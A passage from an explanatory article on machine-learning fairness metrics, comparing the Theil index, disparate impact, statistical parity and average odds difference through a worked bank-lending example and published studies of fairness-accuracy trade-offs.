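The formula for the benefit adds 1 because most inequality measures don't work with negative numbers. This affects the results. The index stays the same when every benefit is doubled, but adding a constant changes it because the same gap becomes smaller relative to the average.

Jin and colleagues study a more general version in which a correct decision gives a benefit of c, a false positive gives c + a and a false negative gives c − a, and they require every benefit to be positive. The Theil index depends on c and a only through their ratio, so benefits of 1, 2 and 3 give the same result as 10, 20 and 30.

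The next table applies several versions to the bank. The benefits are in the order false negative, correct decision, false positive.

| Benefits | Alpha | Model 1 | Model 4 | Approve everyone | Reject everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 (Theil) | 0.139 | 0.069 | 0.057 | 0.693 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 2 | 0.100 | 0.068 | 0.056 | 0.500 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 (Theil) | 0.026 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.057 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 0.125 | 0.176 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

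Raising alpha from 1 to 2 gives more weight to people with high benefits. It shrinks Model 4's advantage over Model 1 but leaves the order of the four policies unchanged. An alpha of 0 can't be used with the usual benefits, because that version of the index takes the logarithm of every benefit and becomes infinite if even one person's benefit is 0.

Changing the benefits has a larger effect. Under the usual benefits, rejecting everyone scores about twelve times as badly as approving everyone. With benefits of 1, 2 and 3, it scores about three times as badly. With 9, 10 and 11, Models 1 and 4 both score about 0.001.

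Jin and colleagues are interested in limiting the index during training, with the developer looking for the most accurate model whose index stays below a chosen value. They prove that with enough data, the index in the sample will be close to that in the population. Their bounds on the gap between the two are tighter when alpha is small and when benefits are close together in relative terms. But they warn that benefits too close together produce index values so small that unfairness becomes hard to see.

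The last row of the table comes from Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2026), in *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, who give a benefit of 1 to every correct decision and 0 to every mistake, with an alpha of 2. This removes the preference for leniency, and Model 4 becomes less fair than Model 1. The formula also simplifies to

index = ½ × (1 / accuracy − 1)

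With these benefits, the most accurate model is always the fairest, and only the split between and within groups adds information beyond accuracy. A paper using these benefits could never report a trade-off between accuracy and the total index, while one using the standard benefits could report a large one, and both could call their metric generalized entropy.

Other measures of inequality would produce different results. *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026) includes an example in which a distribution is somewhat fairer by the Theil index than by the Gini index. For the bank's usual benefits, the Gini index is 0.180 for Model 1, 0.162 for Model 4 and 0.167 for approving everyone. Model 4 is still fairer than Model 1 by this measure, but only slightly, and approving everyone ranks behind Model 4 instead of ahead of it as on the Theil index.

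### Is the Theil index a measure of individual fairness?

Researchers often classify the Theil index as a measure of individual fairness. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), for instance, lists it under that heading beside the best-known definition, from *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011). But the index and that definition differ in a basic way.

Dwork and colleagues start from the principle that a decision system should treat similar people similarly. They assume a measure of the distance between any two people for the task at hand, from 0 for people alike in every relevant respect to 1 for people who are completely different. A model's decisions may be partly random, so each person has some probability of approval. Under their rule, a Lipschitz condition, two people's probabilities can't differ by more than the distance between them. If two loan applicants are 0.1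 apart, their chances of approval can differ by at most 10 percentage points. Within that limit, the lender can choose whatever model serves it best.

Dwork and colleagues describe finding a distance measure as one of the most challenging aspects of their approach. They suggest that a regulator might impose one or a civil rights organisation might propose one, and that it should be public and open to revision.

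The Theil index avoids this difficulty because it needs only predictions and labels, but without other information about people it doesn't measure whether similar people get similar treatment. Suppose two applicants have identical files and the bank approves one and rejects the other. If the first would repay and the second would not, both have a benefit of 1 and the index shows no inequality, although the bank has broken the similarity rule as badly as possible. If the bank instead approves both, it treats them identically, but their benefits are 1 and 2, so the index shows inequality. To avoid that inequality, the bank would have to know which applicant will repay, and the files don't contain that information.

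Speicher and colleagues acknowledge the difference, noting that the similarity rule lacks anonymity because it depends on people's features. They also object that a model always satisfies the rule if it treats everyone alike, whatever people deserve, or if it reverses every decision of a fair model. The Theil index deals well with reversal, since reversing all of Model 1's decisions would quadruple its index to 0.555. It is less good at catching models that treat everyone alike. Speicher and colleagues give releasing every defendant as an example of a policy the similarity rule wrongly accepts, but the comparable policy at the bank, approving everyone, has a lower Theil index than any of the five models.

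The index might be more accurately described as a measure of how unequally a model's errors affect individuals, which is useful to know but different from consistency. Das and colleagues' label of "mixed metric" fits a little better, although the group part is so small that a reader can't detect group unfairness from the total.

### Do individual and group fairness conflict?

The label matters because the long debate about whether individual and group fairness are compatible concerns the similarity rule. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods that try to achieve both, and defines individual fairness by similarity throughout. A conflict between the Theil index and a group metric is therefore neither an example of the conflict described in that review nor evidence for it.

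They conclude that the two are mathematically incompatible except in trivial cases. Suppose a bank's scores average higher in one group, and the bank adjusts its decisions to equalise selection rates. The adjustment has to depend on group membership, because a rule that used only the scores would leave the gap in place. So for some score, the bank approves applicants from one group and rejects applicants from the other. If two such applicants also have identical files, the bank has treated applicants with the same information differently.

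Dwork and colleagues had already proved that the largest gap in selection rates the similarity rule allows equals the Earthmover distance between the groups, which is the average distance people would have to move to turn one group's distribution into the other's. Suppose the only relevant feature is a credit score between 0 and 1, the distance between two people is the difference in their scores, and the unprivileged group's scores are distributed like the privileged group's but 0.1 lower. The Earthmover distance is then 0.1, so a model that follows the rule can have a gap of up to 10 percentage points. If the groups have the same distribution, the rule guarantees statistical parity.

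Dwork and colleagues did not think either statistical parity or the similarity rule was enough alone. With only statistical parity, a firm could deliberately choose unqualified people from a minority and later cite their poor results. With only the similarity rule, a lender could show one loan advertisement to people with good credit and another to people with poor credit. If nearly all members of a minority had poor credit, the lender could make the second advertisement hostile and drive them away while keeping most of its other customers. For such cases, they propose keeping statistical parity, keeping the similarity rule within each group, and relaxing that rule between groups as little as possible.

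Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the two do not conflict in principle. Individual fairness requires someone to decide what makes two people similar, and that decision depends on a view about why groups differ. He imagines a bank whose records show that men repay more often than women. The bank finds that its clerks gave men more time to pay, and that women were more likely to be single parents with unpredictable expenses. If it considers these differences unjust, it can adjust women's records before comparing applicants. A woman with a slightly worse record then counts as similar to a man with a better one, so approving both is consistent with individual fairness. Requiring equal selection rates would apply the same view to groups.

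If the bank instead believes that the difference reflects personal choices, it can compare the raw records. Calibration is a group metric that also fits this view, since it accepts unequal selection rates as long as the scores are equally reliable for both groups. Binns therefore sees the real disagreement as one between two beliefs about the world, either of which can take an individual or a group form. The original paper on the similarity rule partly supports him, since it suggests adjusting the distance to allow for unequal access to resources.

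This answers the claim that a bank must choose between caring about individuals and caring about groups, but it doesn't remove the mathematical result. If a bank measures similarity by raw records, and the groups' records differ, it can't equalise selection rates without treating some similar people differently, unless it ignores the records. Binns would reply that such a bank has no reason to want equal selection rates. But a bank may be unsure why the records differ, or believe that injustice explains half the gap, and then no simple pairing of metrics will suit its view. In their closing remarks, Benítez-Peña and colleagues mention Binns's argument and work suggesting that some trade-offs come from biased data rather than from mathematics.

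His distinction does help explain why even the group part of the Theil index disagrees with the statistical parity difference. With the usual benefits, the between-group part is calculated as if each group deserves its base rate, 60% or 40%, so Model 1 counts as perfect and Model 2 as unfair to the privileged group. Under the statistical parity difference the result is reversed, which makes sense if the gap in repayment itself results from injustice. The bank can't learn from either number why 60 applicants in one group would repay and only 40 in the other.

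## How does the price of fairness depend on the metric?

A bank that starts with Model 1 can bring the average odds difference to 0 without losing accuracy (Model 3). Equalizing selection rates lowers accuracy by one percentage point (Model 2), and halving the Theil index lowers it by six (Model 4). The loss depends on which metric the bank wants to improve, as it does with real models.

### Drawing a trade-off curve

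A trade-off curve shows the highest accuracy that models can reach at each level of unfairness. To draw one, researchers often train the same kind of model several times under increasingly tight fairness limits and plot each model's accuracy against its unfairness. They drop any model if another is better on one measure and at least as good on the other. The remaining models form the Pareto front. *FairRF* (d'Aloisio and Moussa, 2026), for example, searches for models with a low statistical parity difference and high accuracy, and lets the user choose from the whole front.

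The definition of the front in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) leaves the measure of unfairness open, so the same models can form several different fronts. The bank's five models form three:

| Unfairness measured by | Models on the front | Accuracy of the fairest one |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference or disparate impact ratio | 2 and 3 | 79% |
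| Average odds difference | 3 | 80% |
| Theil index | 1, 3 and 4 | 74% |

When fairness is measured by the average odds difference, the front contains only Model 3. This model is as fair as possible and no other model is more accurate, so there is no trade-off. With the Theil index, the front also includes Model 4, although it has the worst statistical parity difference of the five models.

A front built from trained models can overstate how much accuracy must be given up for fairness, because a better method might have kept more. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) estimates the best curve that any method could reach, using only each person's group and probability of a positive label. Any shortfall from that curve comes from the method, not the fairness goal. The best curve is hard to locate with limited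 data, and *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) shows that the resulting errors affect the groups unequally.

### What equal selection rates cost a perfect model

A perfect model scores 0 on both the average odds difference and the Theil index, so on those metrics fairness and accuracy conflict only because real predictions are imperfect. But disparate impact and statistical parity difference compare selection rates, so when base rates differ between groups, a perfect model can reach parity only if some of its correct predictions are changed to wrong ones.

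Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved how many mistakes this takes. If a model selects both groups at the same rate, then

error rate u + error rate p ≥ size of the gap in base rates

If 60 people in a group would repay and the bank approves only 50, it must wrongly reject at least 10 of them. In general, a group's error rate is at least the difference between its selection rate and its base rate. If two groups have base rates of 60% and 40% but the same selection rate, these differences add up to at least 20 points, and so do the groups' error rates.

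At least one group must therefore have an error rate of 10% or more. The bank's two groups are the same size, so its accuracy under parity can't exceed 90%, however good its information is. It could reach 90% by approving 50 people in each group, which means refusing 10 privileged applicants who would repay and lending to 10 unprivileged applicants who would not. If it accepted a statistical parity difference of −0.10 instead of 0, it could reach 95%. In the Adult dataset, 31% of men and 11% of women have a high income, so no model with equal selection rates can have an error rate below 10% for both sexes.

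A bank with perfect information would lose ten points of accuracy by enforcing parity, but the bank with Model 1 loses only one. The perfectly informed bank makes a mistake every time it changes a decision to reach parity. A bank with weaker information can change its decisions about people whose chance of repaying is close to 50%, and nearly half of those decisions would have been wrong anyway. So when a study finds that parity barely reduces accuracy, the reason may just be that its models predict poorly.

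The loss of overall accuracy also depends on the sizes of the groups, as Zhao and Gordon point out. Suppose 950 of 1,000 applicants were privileged and 50 were not, with base rates unchanged. A bank with perfect information could approve 60% of each group, making no mistakes about privileged applicants and 10 mistakes about the 50 unprivileged ones. A paper that reported only the overall accuracy of 99% would leave out the 20% error rate in the smaller group.

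### The best cut-offs for each goal

Most models produce a score, and the bank approves everyone above a cut-off. If accuracy is the only goal, the best cut-off is a 50% chance of repaying for every applicant. Fairness goals change the cut-offs in different ways, which explains much of the difference in how much accuracy is lost.

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, worked out the best rules for deciding which defendants to detain before trial, assuming that the authorities want to prevent violent crime but count each detention as a harm. Without a fairness constraint, the best rule detains everyone above a single level of risk. Under statistical parity, it detains the same proportion of each group, choosing the riskiest people in each, which generally requires a different cut-off for each group. Any other rule with equal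 proportions would detain someone while releasing a riskier person from the same group, and swapping the two would prevent more crime. Equalising error rates among people who would not offend also requires separate cut-offs, but these differ from the ones for statistical parity.

Sharma and colleagues give formulas for these cut-offs when the aim is accuracy. Let λ be the number of points of accuracy the bank would give up to narrow the gap between the groups by one point. If the privileged group is ahead, the best cut-offs for narrowing the gap in selection rates are

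privileged: 0.5 + λ / (2 × group's share of all applicants)

unprivileged: 0.5 − λ / (2 × group's share of all applicants)

To narrow the gap in true positive rates, the bank needs the share of all applicants who belong to the group and would repay, which is 0.30 for the privileged group and 0.20 for the unprivileged group. The best cut-offs are

privileged: 1 / (2 − λ / 0.30)

unprivileged: 1 / (2 + λ / 0.20)

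With λ at 0.06, the cut-offs are 56% and 44% for the gap in selection rates, and 55.6% and 43.5% for the gap in true positive rates. They differ because refusing any privileged applicant narrows the gap in selection rates by the same amount, but narrows the gap in true positive rates only if that person would have repaid.

The Theil index ignores groups, so a bank that wants to lower it has no reason to set different cut-offs for different groups. The bank lowers a single cut-off for everyone towards an 18% chance of repaying, below which extra loans no longer improve Model 1's index. Applicants with a chance between 18% and 50% are more likely to default than repay, so lending to them quickly reduces accuracy.

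*Fairness vs Performance* (2026) shows that, for some fairness metrics, the Pareto front can include rules that set a maximum score instead of a minimum. These rules prefer people who are less likely to succeed.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated how three fairness constraints would affect violent crime, using data on 3,377 defendants in Broward County, the source of the COMPAS data. Every rule detained 30% of defendants. The rule that only maximised safety detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white ones. Compared with that rule, statistical parity raised violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 9%. Equal detention rates among people who would not commit a violent crime raised it by 7%. (If release is the favourable outcome, this constraint is an equal opportunity difference of 0.) Equal detention rates among defendants with similar numbers of prior convictions raised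 it by 4%, but this figure depends heavily on which factors the analyst treats as legitimate reasons for detention. If all factors count as legitimate, the constraint has no effect.

### Seventeen methods, many pairs of metrics

*A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) is the largest test of how the choice of metric changes the assessment of real methods. It applied 17 mitigation methods to seven kinds of model on eight tasks from five datasets, including Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, and repeated each run 50 times. It measured fairness with four metrics: the statistical parity difference, the average absolute odds difference (which the paper calls average odds difference), the equal opportunity difference and the gap in error rates.

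To decide whether a method achieved a good trade-off, they compared it with a deliberately crude one called Fairea, which takes the original model's predictions and randomly replaces a growing share of them with the most common label. Once every prediction is the same, the groups are treated equally but the model is useless. For instance, if the bank replaced 40% of Model 1's decisions with approvals, its statistical parity difference would change from −0.20 to −0.12, and its accuracy would fall from 80% to about 68%. Model 3 has the same statistical parity difference of −0.12 but an accuracy of 80%, so it easily beats the crude method.

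Chen and colleagues sorted the results into five classes. A method could improve both fairness and performance ("win-win"), worsen both ("lose-lose"), or improve performance but worsen fairness. When a method improved fairness but worsened performance, they called the trade-off good if it beat the Fairea baseline and poor otherwise.

The share of win-win or good results ranged from 42%, for average absolute odds difference paired with accuracy, to 59%, for statistical parity difference paired with balanced accuracy. Fairness improved significantly in 59% of applications when measured by statistical parity difference, compared with 50% when measured by average absolute odds difference and 24% when measured by the gap in error rates.

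Two versions of reject option classification show the effect most clearly. This method changes the decisions a model is least sure about, usually in favour of the unprivileged group, and users can tune it to a chosen metric.

| Version tuned to | Lose-lose by statistical parity difference | Lose-lose by average absolute odds difference |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference | 1.3% | 22.6% |
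| Average absolute odds difference | 32.0% | 17.3% |

Both columns pair the fairness metric with accuracy. Chen and colleagues did not count how many individual verdicts changed, but the table implies a minimum because both columns cover the same runs. Changing the metric must have changed the verdict in at least 21% of runs for the version tuned to statistical parity difference, and in at least about 15% for the other version.

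The study leaves out the Theil index, and Fairea would probably not work for it. Fairea failed for the gap in error rates because giving everyone the same label can widen that gap. On Adult, the most common label is a low income, and predicting it for everyone gives a Theil index of 0.285, about twice Model 1's. This would make the model both less accurate and less fair, so there would be no trade-off to compare other methods against.

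More recent methods seem less sensitive to the choice among group metrics. In *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*, Xiao, Xue and colleagues (2025) weaken the link between group and label by changing the recorded group of some privileged people with favourable labels in the training data. Averaged over their tasks, this cut the statistical parity difference by 46.9%, the equal opportunity difference by 51.0% and the average odds difference by 58.1%, and it beat the Fairea baseline in 79.9% of cases. d'Aloisio and Moussa optimised only statistical parity difference and accuracy, but report significant improvements on other fairness metrics. So tuning a model to one group metric does not have to harm the others, although Chen and colleagues' results show that it often does.

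### Why some field studies find almost no cost

*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) examines four programmes that could help only a limited number of people or projects. A county in Kansas could offer mental health support to 500 people at risk of returning to jail. San Jose could not inspect all its apartment buildings every year, and El Salvador's education ministry could support only some of the students likely to drop out. The fourth case used public data from a website that raises money for classrooms.

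The researchers measured performance by precision, the share of those selected who really had the problem. They measured fairness by comparing true positive rates between groups, here the share of people in need whom the programme reaches. The original models had large gaps. In Kansas the rate was about 50% higher for white people than for others, and the gap among students was even larger. The researchers then set a separate cut-off for each group to equalise the rates, without changing the number of people selected, and tested the cut-offs on later data. The gaps shrank substantially, and precision never changed by more than one percentage point.

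Scarcity helps to explain this. Suppose the bank could make only 20 loans and knew who would repay. It could give 10 loans to each group for equal selection rates, or 12 to the privileged group and 8 to the unprivileged group for equal true positive rates. Every borrower would repay in both cases, so the bank could meet either goal without adding defaults, but not both at once. When predictions are imperfect, meeting either goal means swapping people just above one cut-off for people just below another, and their risks are often similar. These conditions are common in public services, but they don't hold for a lender that can approve everyone who qualifies.

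How large a trade-off looks also depends on the units. Model 2 is one percentage point less accurate than Model 1, but it makes 42 mistakes instead of 40, which is 5% more. Corbett-Davies and colleagues report their trade-offs in relative terms. If 10% of released defendants committed a violent crime, a 9% increase would raise that to 10.9%, a change of less than one percentage point. Part of the apparent conflict between their results and those of Rodolfa and colleagues may therefore come from how each team expressed the trade-off.

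### Accuracy, balanced accuracy and profit

The price of fairness also depends on how the bank measures performance. Suppose the bank earns one unit of profit on each loan an applicant repays.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 79% | 80% | 74% |
| Profit if a default costs 0.5 units | 70 | 68.5 | 70 | 72.5 |
| Profit if a default costs 2 units | 40 | 37 | 40 | −1 |

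Model 4 makes 17 more good loans than Model 1 and 29 more bad ones. If defaults cost little, the bank makes more money with Model 4, so halving the Theil index has a negative price. If a default costs twice what a good loan earns, the same change wipes out the bank's profit. Accuracy gives each bad loan the same weight as each good one.

When one label is rare, measuring performance by balanced accuracy instead of accuracy can change the result. Across all of Chen and colleagues' tasks, the version of reject option classification tuned to equal opportunity difference ranked 2nd of the 17 methods at preserving balanced accuracy, but 11th at preserving accuracy. Accuracy fell significantly in 66% of all applications of the methods, compared with 42% for the least affected of the 11 performance metrics. A paper that reports only accuracy will therefore tend to make the loss in performance from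 improving fairness look large.

### Is accuracy on biased labels a real cost?

All these prices assume that the labels are right. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes, 2020) distinguishes two ways bias can enter the data. It can distort people's recorded characteristics, or it can distort the label, so that the data contain a biased decision instead of an unobserved fair score.

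Distorted labels can make fairness appear to reduce accuracy when it actually increases it. Suppose again that the bank uses its former loan officers' decisions as labels, and that the officers refused 10 unprivileged applicants who would have repaid. A model that copies the officers has a measured accuracy of 100%. A model that approves exactly the people who would repay has a measured accuracy of 95%, because it disagrees with the officers about those 10. Switching to the second model improves the statistical parity difference from −0.30 to −0.20, so a researcher would report that improving fairness lowered accuracy by five percentage points. Measured against actual repayment, however, accuracy rose from 95% to 100%.

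Measured against the officers' labels, the better model also has a worse average odds difference than the copying model and a worse Theil index (0.017 instead of 0). In Chen and colleagues' terms, replacing the biased model with the correct one would be lose-lose on these metrics. Del Barrio and colleagues nevertheless recommend equalized odds for data with biased decisions, especially when the truth about past decisions is available. Without that information, the recommendation is hard to defend.

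The objection that labels are biased is strong when they record human judgements and much weaker when they record repayments, since an unpaid loan is a real loss. The Broward County estimates fall in between. They count arrests for violent crime, which are a biased and incomplete record of harm, but some of the extra crimes would have real victims. A researcher who thinks the labels are biased should say by how much and in which direction, because the objection alone doesn't show that fairness involves no trade-off.

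### Does privacy change fairness, and by which metric?

Differential privacy protects people by adding random noise, so that the result reveals little about whether any one person's record was in the data. Earlier research found that it reduced accuracy more for unprivileged groups. But when Arcolezi and colleagues added noise to several sensitive attributes in the training data, fairness improved slightly and performance hardly changed. They used several group metrics, including the gap in accuracy between groups, so the choice of metric can't fully explain the different result. Much of the earlier work had added noise during training instead.

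Suleymanov and colleagues found that differential privacy improved the fairness metrics of most models they tested, but often only because accuracy had fallen in every group and the gaps had narrowed. In one test on COMPAS, a private random forest was about 37 percentage points less accurate than the non-private one for white defendants with the favourable label, and 30 points less accurate for other defendants with that label. It was about 13 points more accurate for people with the unfavourable label. The private model had moved towards predicting the unfavourable label for everyone.

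Such a shift affects the four metrics differently. Rejecting everyone gives a perfect statistical parity difference and average odds difference but a very poor Theil index. Cutting lending to both groups by the same proportion improves the statistical parity difference but leaves the disparate impact ratio unchanged. A claim that privacy improves fairness therefore needs at least the selection rates and true positive rates to support it.

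The fairness metric can affect privacy only indirectly, because Suleymanov and colleagues' measure of privacy risk doesn't depend on it. A developer who wants equal selection rates may choose a different mitigation method from one who wants equal error rates, and the methods affected privacy risk differently. One that imposes fairness constraints during training reduced the risk for random forests but did poorly with decision trees and neural networks. Methods with different fairness goals also differ in how they change the data or the model, so these experiments can't separate the effect of the goal from the effect of the technique.

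## How often do the metrics agree on real data?

On real data, the disparate impact ratio, the statistical parity difference and the average odds difference usually improve or worsen together when a developer changes a model. The Theil index follows them much less predictably. The three group metrics still often lead to different conclusions about whether a particular model is fair enough, because metrics that rise and fall together can reach their ideal values at different points.

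### Evidence that the group metrics move together

To demonstrate AIF360, Bellamy and colleagues tested nine mitigation methods on Adult, German Credit and COMPAS, using 25 random splits of each dataset into training, validation and test data. They plotted the three group metrics and the equal opportunity difference against balanced accuracy, and remarked that all four metrics seemed to be correlated in the graph for race on Adult. They judged this by eye, and some agreement was inevitable because the formulas share many of the same rates.

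In the same graphs, the fairness metrics varied far more between random splits than balanced accuracy did, especially on the small German Credit dataset. Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2019) found a similar problem in *A Comparative Study of Fairness-Enhancing Interventions in Machine Learning*. According to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, the methods they compared were sensitive to how the data was split into training and test sets. Two studies can therefore disagree even if they use the same metric and dataset.

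To measure how well fairness metrics agree, Majumder, Chakraborty and colleagues (*Fair Enough*, 2021) trained logistic regression models on seven datasets, with and without two mitigation methods, and calculated 26 metrics on 25 test sets per dataset. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between each pair of metrics. This correlation is 1 if two metrics rank the results in the same order, −1 if they rank them in reverse order, and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. A clustering algorithm grouped the most strongly correlated metrics together, producing seven clusters.

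| Metric | What else is in its cluster |
|---|---|
| Disparate impact ratio, statistical parity difference, average odds difference | Gaps in true positive, false positive and false negative rates, and ratios of the last two |
| Theil index | The generalized entropy index and another measure calculated from it |
| Average absolute odds difference | A measure of how far a model amplifies differences already in the data |
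| Between-group part of the Theil index | Between-group parts of similar indices |

The algorithm treated a correlation of −0.9 as being as strong as one of 0.9, so metrics in the same cluster carry similar information but don't necessarily improve together. The signed and absolute versions of the average odds difference were in separate clusters. If every model had favoured the privileged group on both true and false positives, the two versions would have differed only in sign and been in the same cluster. Some models must therefore have favoured the unprivileged group on at least one of them.

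Majumder and colleagues also classified each unmitigated model as fair or unfair, using the ranges recommended in AIF360 (−0.1 to 0.1 for metrics with an ideal value of 0, and 0.8 to 1.2 for ratios). The classifications based on statistical parity difference and average odds difference matched on all seven datasets. Disparate impact led to a different classification on only one, a dataset of student grades, where the model counted as unfair. The Theil index matched the statistical parity difference on six datasets, even though it belongs to a different cluster.

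The Theil results depend mainly on how predictable each dataset is, because a model that makes equal numbers of false positives and false negatives passes a Theil limit of 0.1 if its error rate is below about 14%. The results for German Credit are doubtful, because the table lists the gap in true positive rates as fair and the gap in false negative rates as unfair, although these two gaps always have the same size.

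Anahideh, Nezami and Asudeh (2021) looked for a small set of metrics that could represent the rest. They started with 16 group metrics, including disparate impact, statistical parity difference and average odds difference but not the Theil index, and used five types of model on four datasets. To get a wide range of metric values, they trained 1,000 models at a time, randomly varying how much of the training data came from each combination of group and label. They repeated this 30 times and averaged the correlations between metrics.

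The correlations between metrics depended on both the dataset and the type of model. They were generally weaker for neural networks than for simpler models, so a developer using a neural network would need to check more metrics. Using a mitigation method to improve one metric also improved the metrics that correlated strongly with it, but others could get worse. On German Credit, for example, the gap in positive predictive values had a correlation of only 0.02 with the average absolute odds difference, and reducing the odds difference made the gap worse.

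This method probably overstates how closely the metrics would agree on the models a developer considers. Changing the mix of training data so drastically produces some models that give one group favourable predictions very often and others that rarely do, and large differences in this rate move all the group metrics at once. A developer usually chooses among models that are much more alike.

### Who gains when the gaps narrow?

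A more direct test is whether the metrics change together when someone applies a mitigation method. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied eight methods to 32 tasks, each combining a dataset, a protected attribute and a type of model. For each of the 256 pairs of method and task, it averaged 20 runs and calculated how much the method changed each metric. The changes in the absolute values of the statistical parity difference, the equal opportunity difference and the average odds difference were positively correlated.

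They also recorded what happened to each group. The table shows in how many of the 256 pairs each rate changed significantly.

| | Privileged group: fell | Privileged group: rose | Unprivileged group: fell | Unprivileged group: rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 133 | 19 | 8 | 164 |
| True positive rate | 130 | 19 | 11 | 142 |
| False positive rate | 117 | 17 | 7 | 156 |

These counts help explain why the metrics agree. The methods mostly made models stricter towards the privileged group and more lenient towards the unprivileged group. That narrows the gaps in selection rates, true positive rates and false positive rates together, so all three metrics improve. A method that made predictions about the unprivileged group more accurate would instead raise that group's true positive rate and lower its false positive rate, which might leave the average odds difference unchanged. The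 positive correlation is therefore partly a result of how current mitigation methods work, and it could weaken if developers adopted different kinds of methods.

A group's selection rate can rise with little benefit to the people who deserve the favourable outcome. Equalized odds post-processing, a common method, raised the unprivileged group's average selection rate from 34.8% to 39.2%. The group's true positive rate rose by 2.6 percentage points, from 60.5% to 63.1%, while its false positive rate rose by 5.8 points, from 22.9% to 28.7%. In lending, most of such an increase in the selection rate could come from loans to people who would default.

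Chen and colleagues call the pattern a zero-sum trade-off, since one group gains while the other loses. Earlier research on images and text had found a worse pattern, in which methods closed gaps by lowering performance for everyone. When Chen and colleagues applied the best recent method only to unprivileged people, they still gained, the privileged group lost nothing and overall accuracy was about the same. The overall selection rate was only about one percentage point higher than when the method was applied to everyone. A bank that can make a few more loans could use this approach, but an employer with a fixed number of jobs could not.

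All these studies trained conventional models on tables of records. None tested whether the metrics also correlate when a language model makes the decisions.

### How correlated metrics give opposite verdicts

Correlation measures whether two metrics move together but doesn't account for each metric's ideal value. For example, suppose the bank starts with Model 3 and gradually becomes more lenient towards unprivileged applicants, raising their two rates by the same amount each time, while leaving its decisions about privileged applicants unchanged.

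| Unprivileged: true, false positives | Disparate impact ratio | Statistical parity difference | Average odds difference | Theil index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 9 | 0.696 | −0.17 | −0.05 | 0.146 |
| 32, 12 (Model 3) | 0.786 | −0.12 | 0 | 0.139 |
| 34, 15 | 0.875 | −0.07 | +0.05 | 0.131 |
| 38, 21 | 1.054 | +0.03 | +0.15 | 0.115 |

The correlation between the average odds difference and the statistical parity difference is exactly 1 here, since the statistical parity difference is always 0.12 lower. This gap arises because the groups have different base rates. But if an auditor accepts any difference between −0.1 and 0.1, the models in the top two rows pass on average odds difference and fail on statistical parity difference, the next one passes on both, and the last one fails only on average odds difference.

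When the metrics are compared by the size of each difference, as Chen and colleagues do, the statistical parity difference and the average odds difference agree about very unequal models and conflict about models that are already close to fair. If a model strongly favours the privileged group, greater leniency towards the unprivileged group improves both metrics. Once the average odds difference reaches 0, further leniency makes it worse while the statistical parity difference continues to improve. Most experiments start from an unmitigated model with a large gap, so they mainly cover the range where the metrics agree. A developer choosing between several mitigated models is more likely to face the conflict.

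In the bank example, even the Theil index agrees with the other metrics, because the bank is making more loans. It does not agree if the bank narrows the gap by rejecting more applicants from the privileged group.

Credit data from a real bank show similar conflicts. Moldovan (2022), in *Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring*, tested 12 mitigation methods on German Credit and on 21,568 consumer loans from a Romanian bank, and reported all four metrics. The unprivileged group consisted of applicants under 25. These are some of the results for the Romanian loans:

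| Method | Disparate impact ratio | Statistical parity difference | Average odds difference | Theil index | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.184 | −0.591 | −0.395 | 0.290 | 77.6% |
| Reweighing | 0.818 | −0.127 | −0.026 | 0.303 | 76.4% |
| Reject option classification | 0.984 | −0.010 | +0.153 | 0.313 | 71.4% |
| Optimized pre-processing | 0.000 | −0.335 | −0.284 | 0.962 | 56.6% |
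| Disparate impact remover | 0.964 | −0.035 | −0.059 | 0.019 | 50.7% |

Reweighing gives training records different weights so that group and label are no longer related. Both reweighing and reject option classification greatly improved all three group metrics, so in a correlation they would count as evidence that the metrics agree. Yet someone who wants equal selection rates would choose reject option classification, which leaves a difference of only −0.010, while someone who wants equal treatment of people with the same true label would choose reweighing, because reject option classification now favours younger applicants by 0.153.

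The metrics disagreed more seriously on optimized pre-processing. The statistical parity difference and the average odds difference both improved, so a paper that reported only those two could describe the result as progress, but the disparate impact ratio fell from 0.184 to 0. Judging by the reported ratio and statistical parity difference, the original model approved roughly 72% of older applicants and 13% of younger ones. After pre-processing, it approved about 34% of older applicants and none of the younger ones.

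Across both datasets, Moldovan reports usable and distinct group results for 22 combinations of method and dataset. (One method has no group results for the Romanian loans, and two others have identical rows, which looks like a copying error.) If the fair range is 0.8 to 1.25 for disparate impact and −0.1 to 0.1 for the two difference metrics, disparate impact and statistical parity difference disagree on whether the result is fair in 7 of the 22 cases. Statistical parity difference and average odds difference disagree in 6.

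The ratio and the difference disagree so often partly because their usual limits don't match. A ratio of 0.8 corresponds to a difference of −0.1 only if the model selects 50% of the privileged group. Most of these lending models approve more than half of that group, so the ratio is usually the easier test to pass, and in 6 of the 7 conflicts only the ratio passes. Two of the results for German Credit combine a ratio below 1 with a positive difference. A single model can't produce that combination, so either a sign is wrong or averaging several runs has distorted the figures.

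### One method in eight settings

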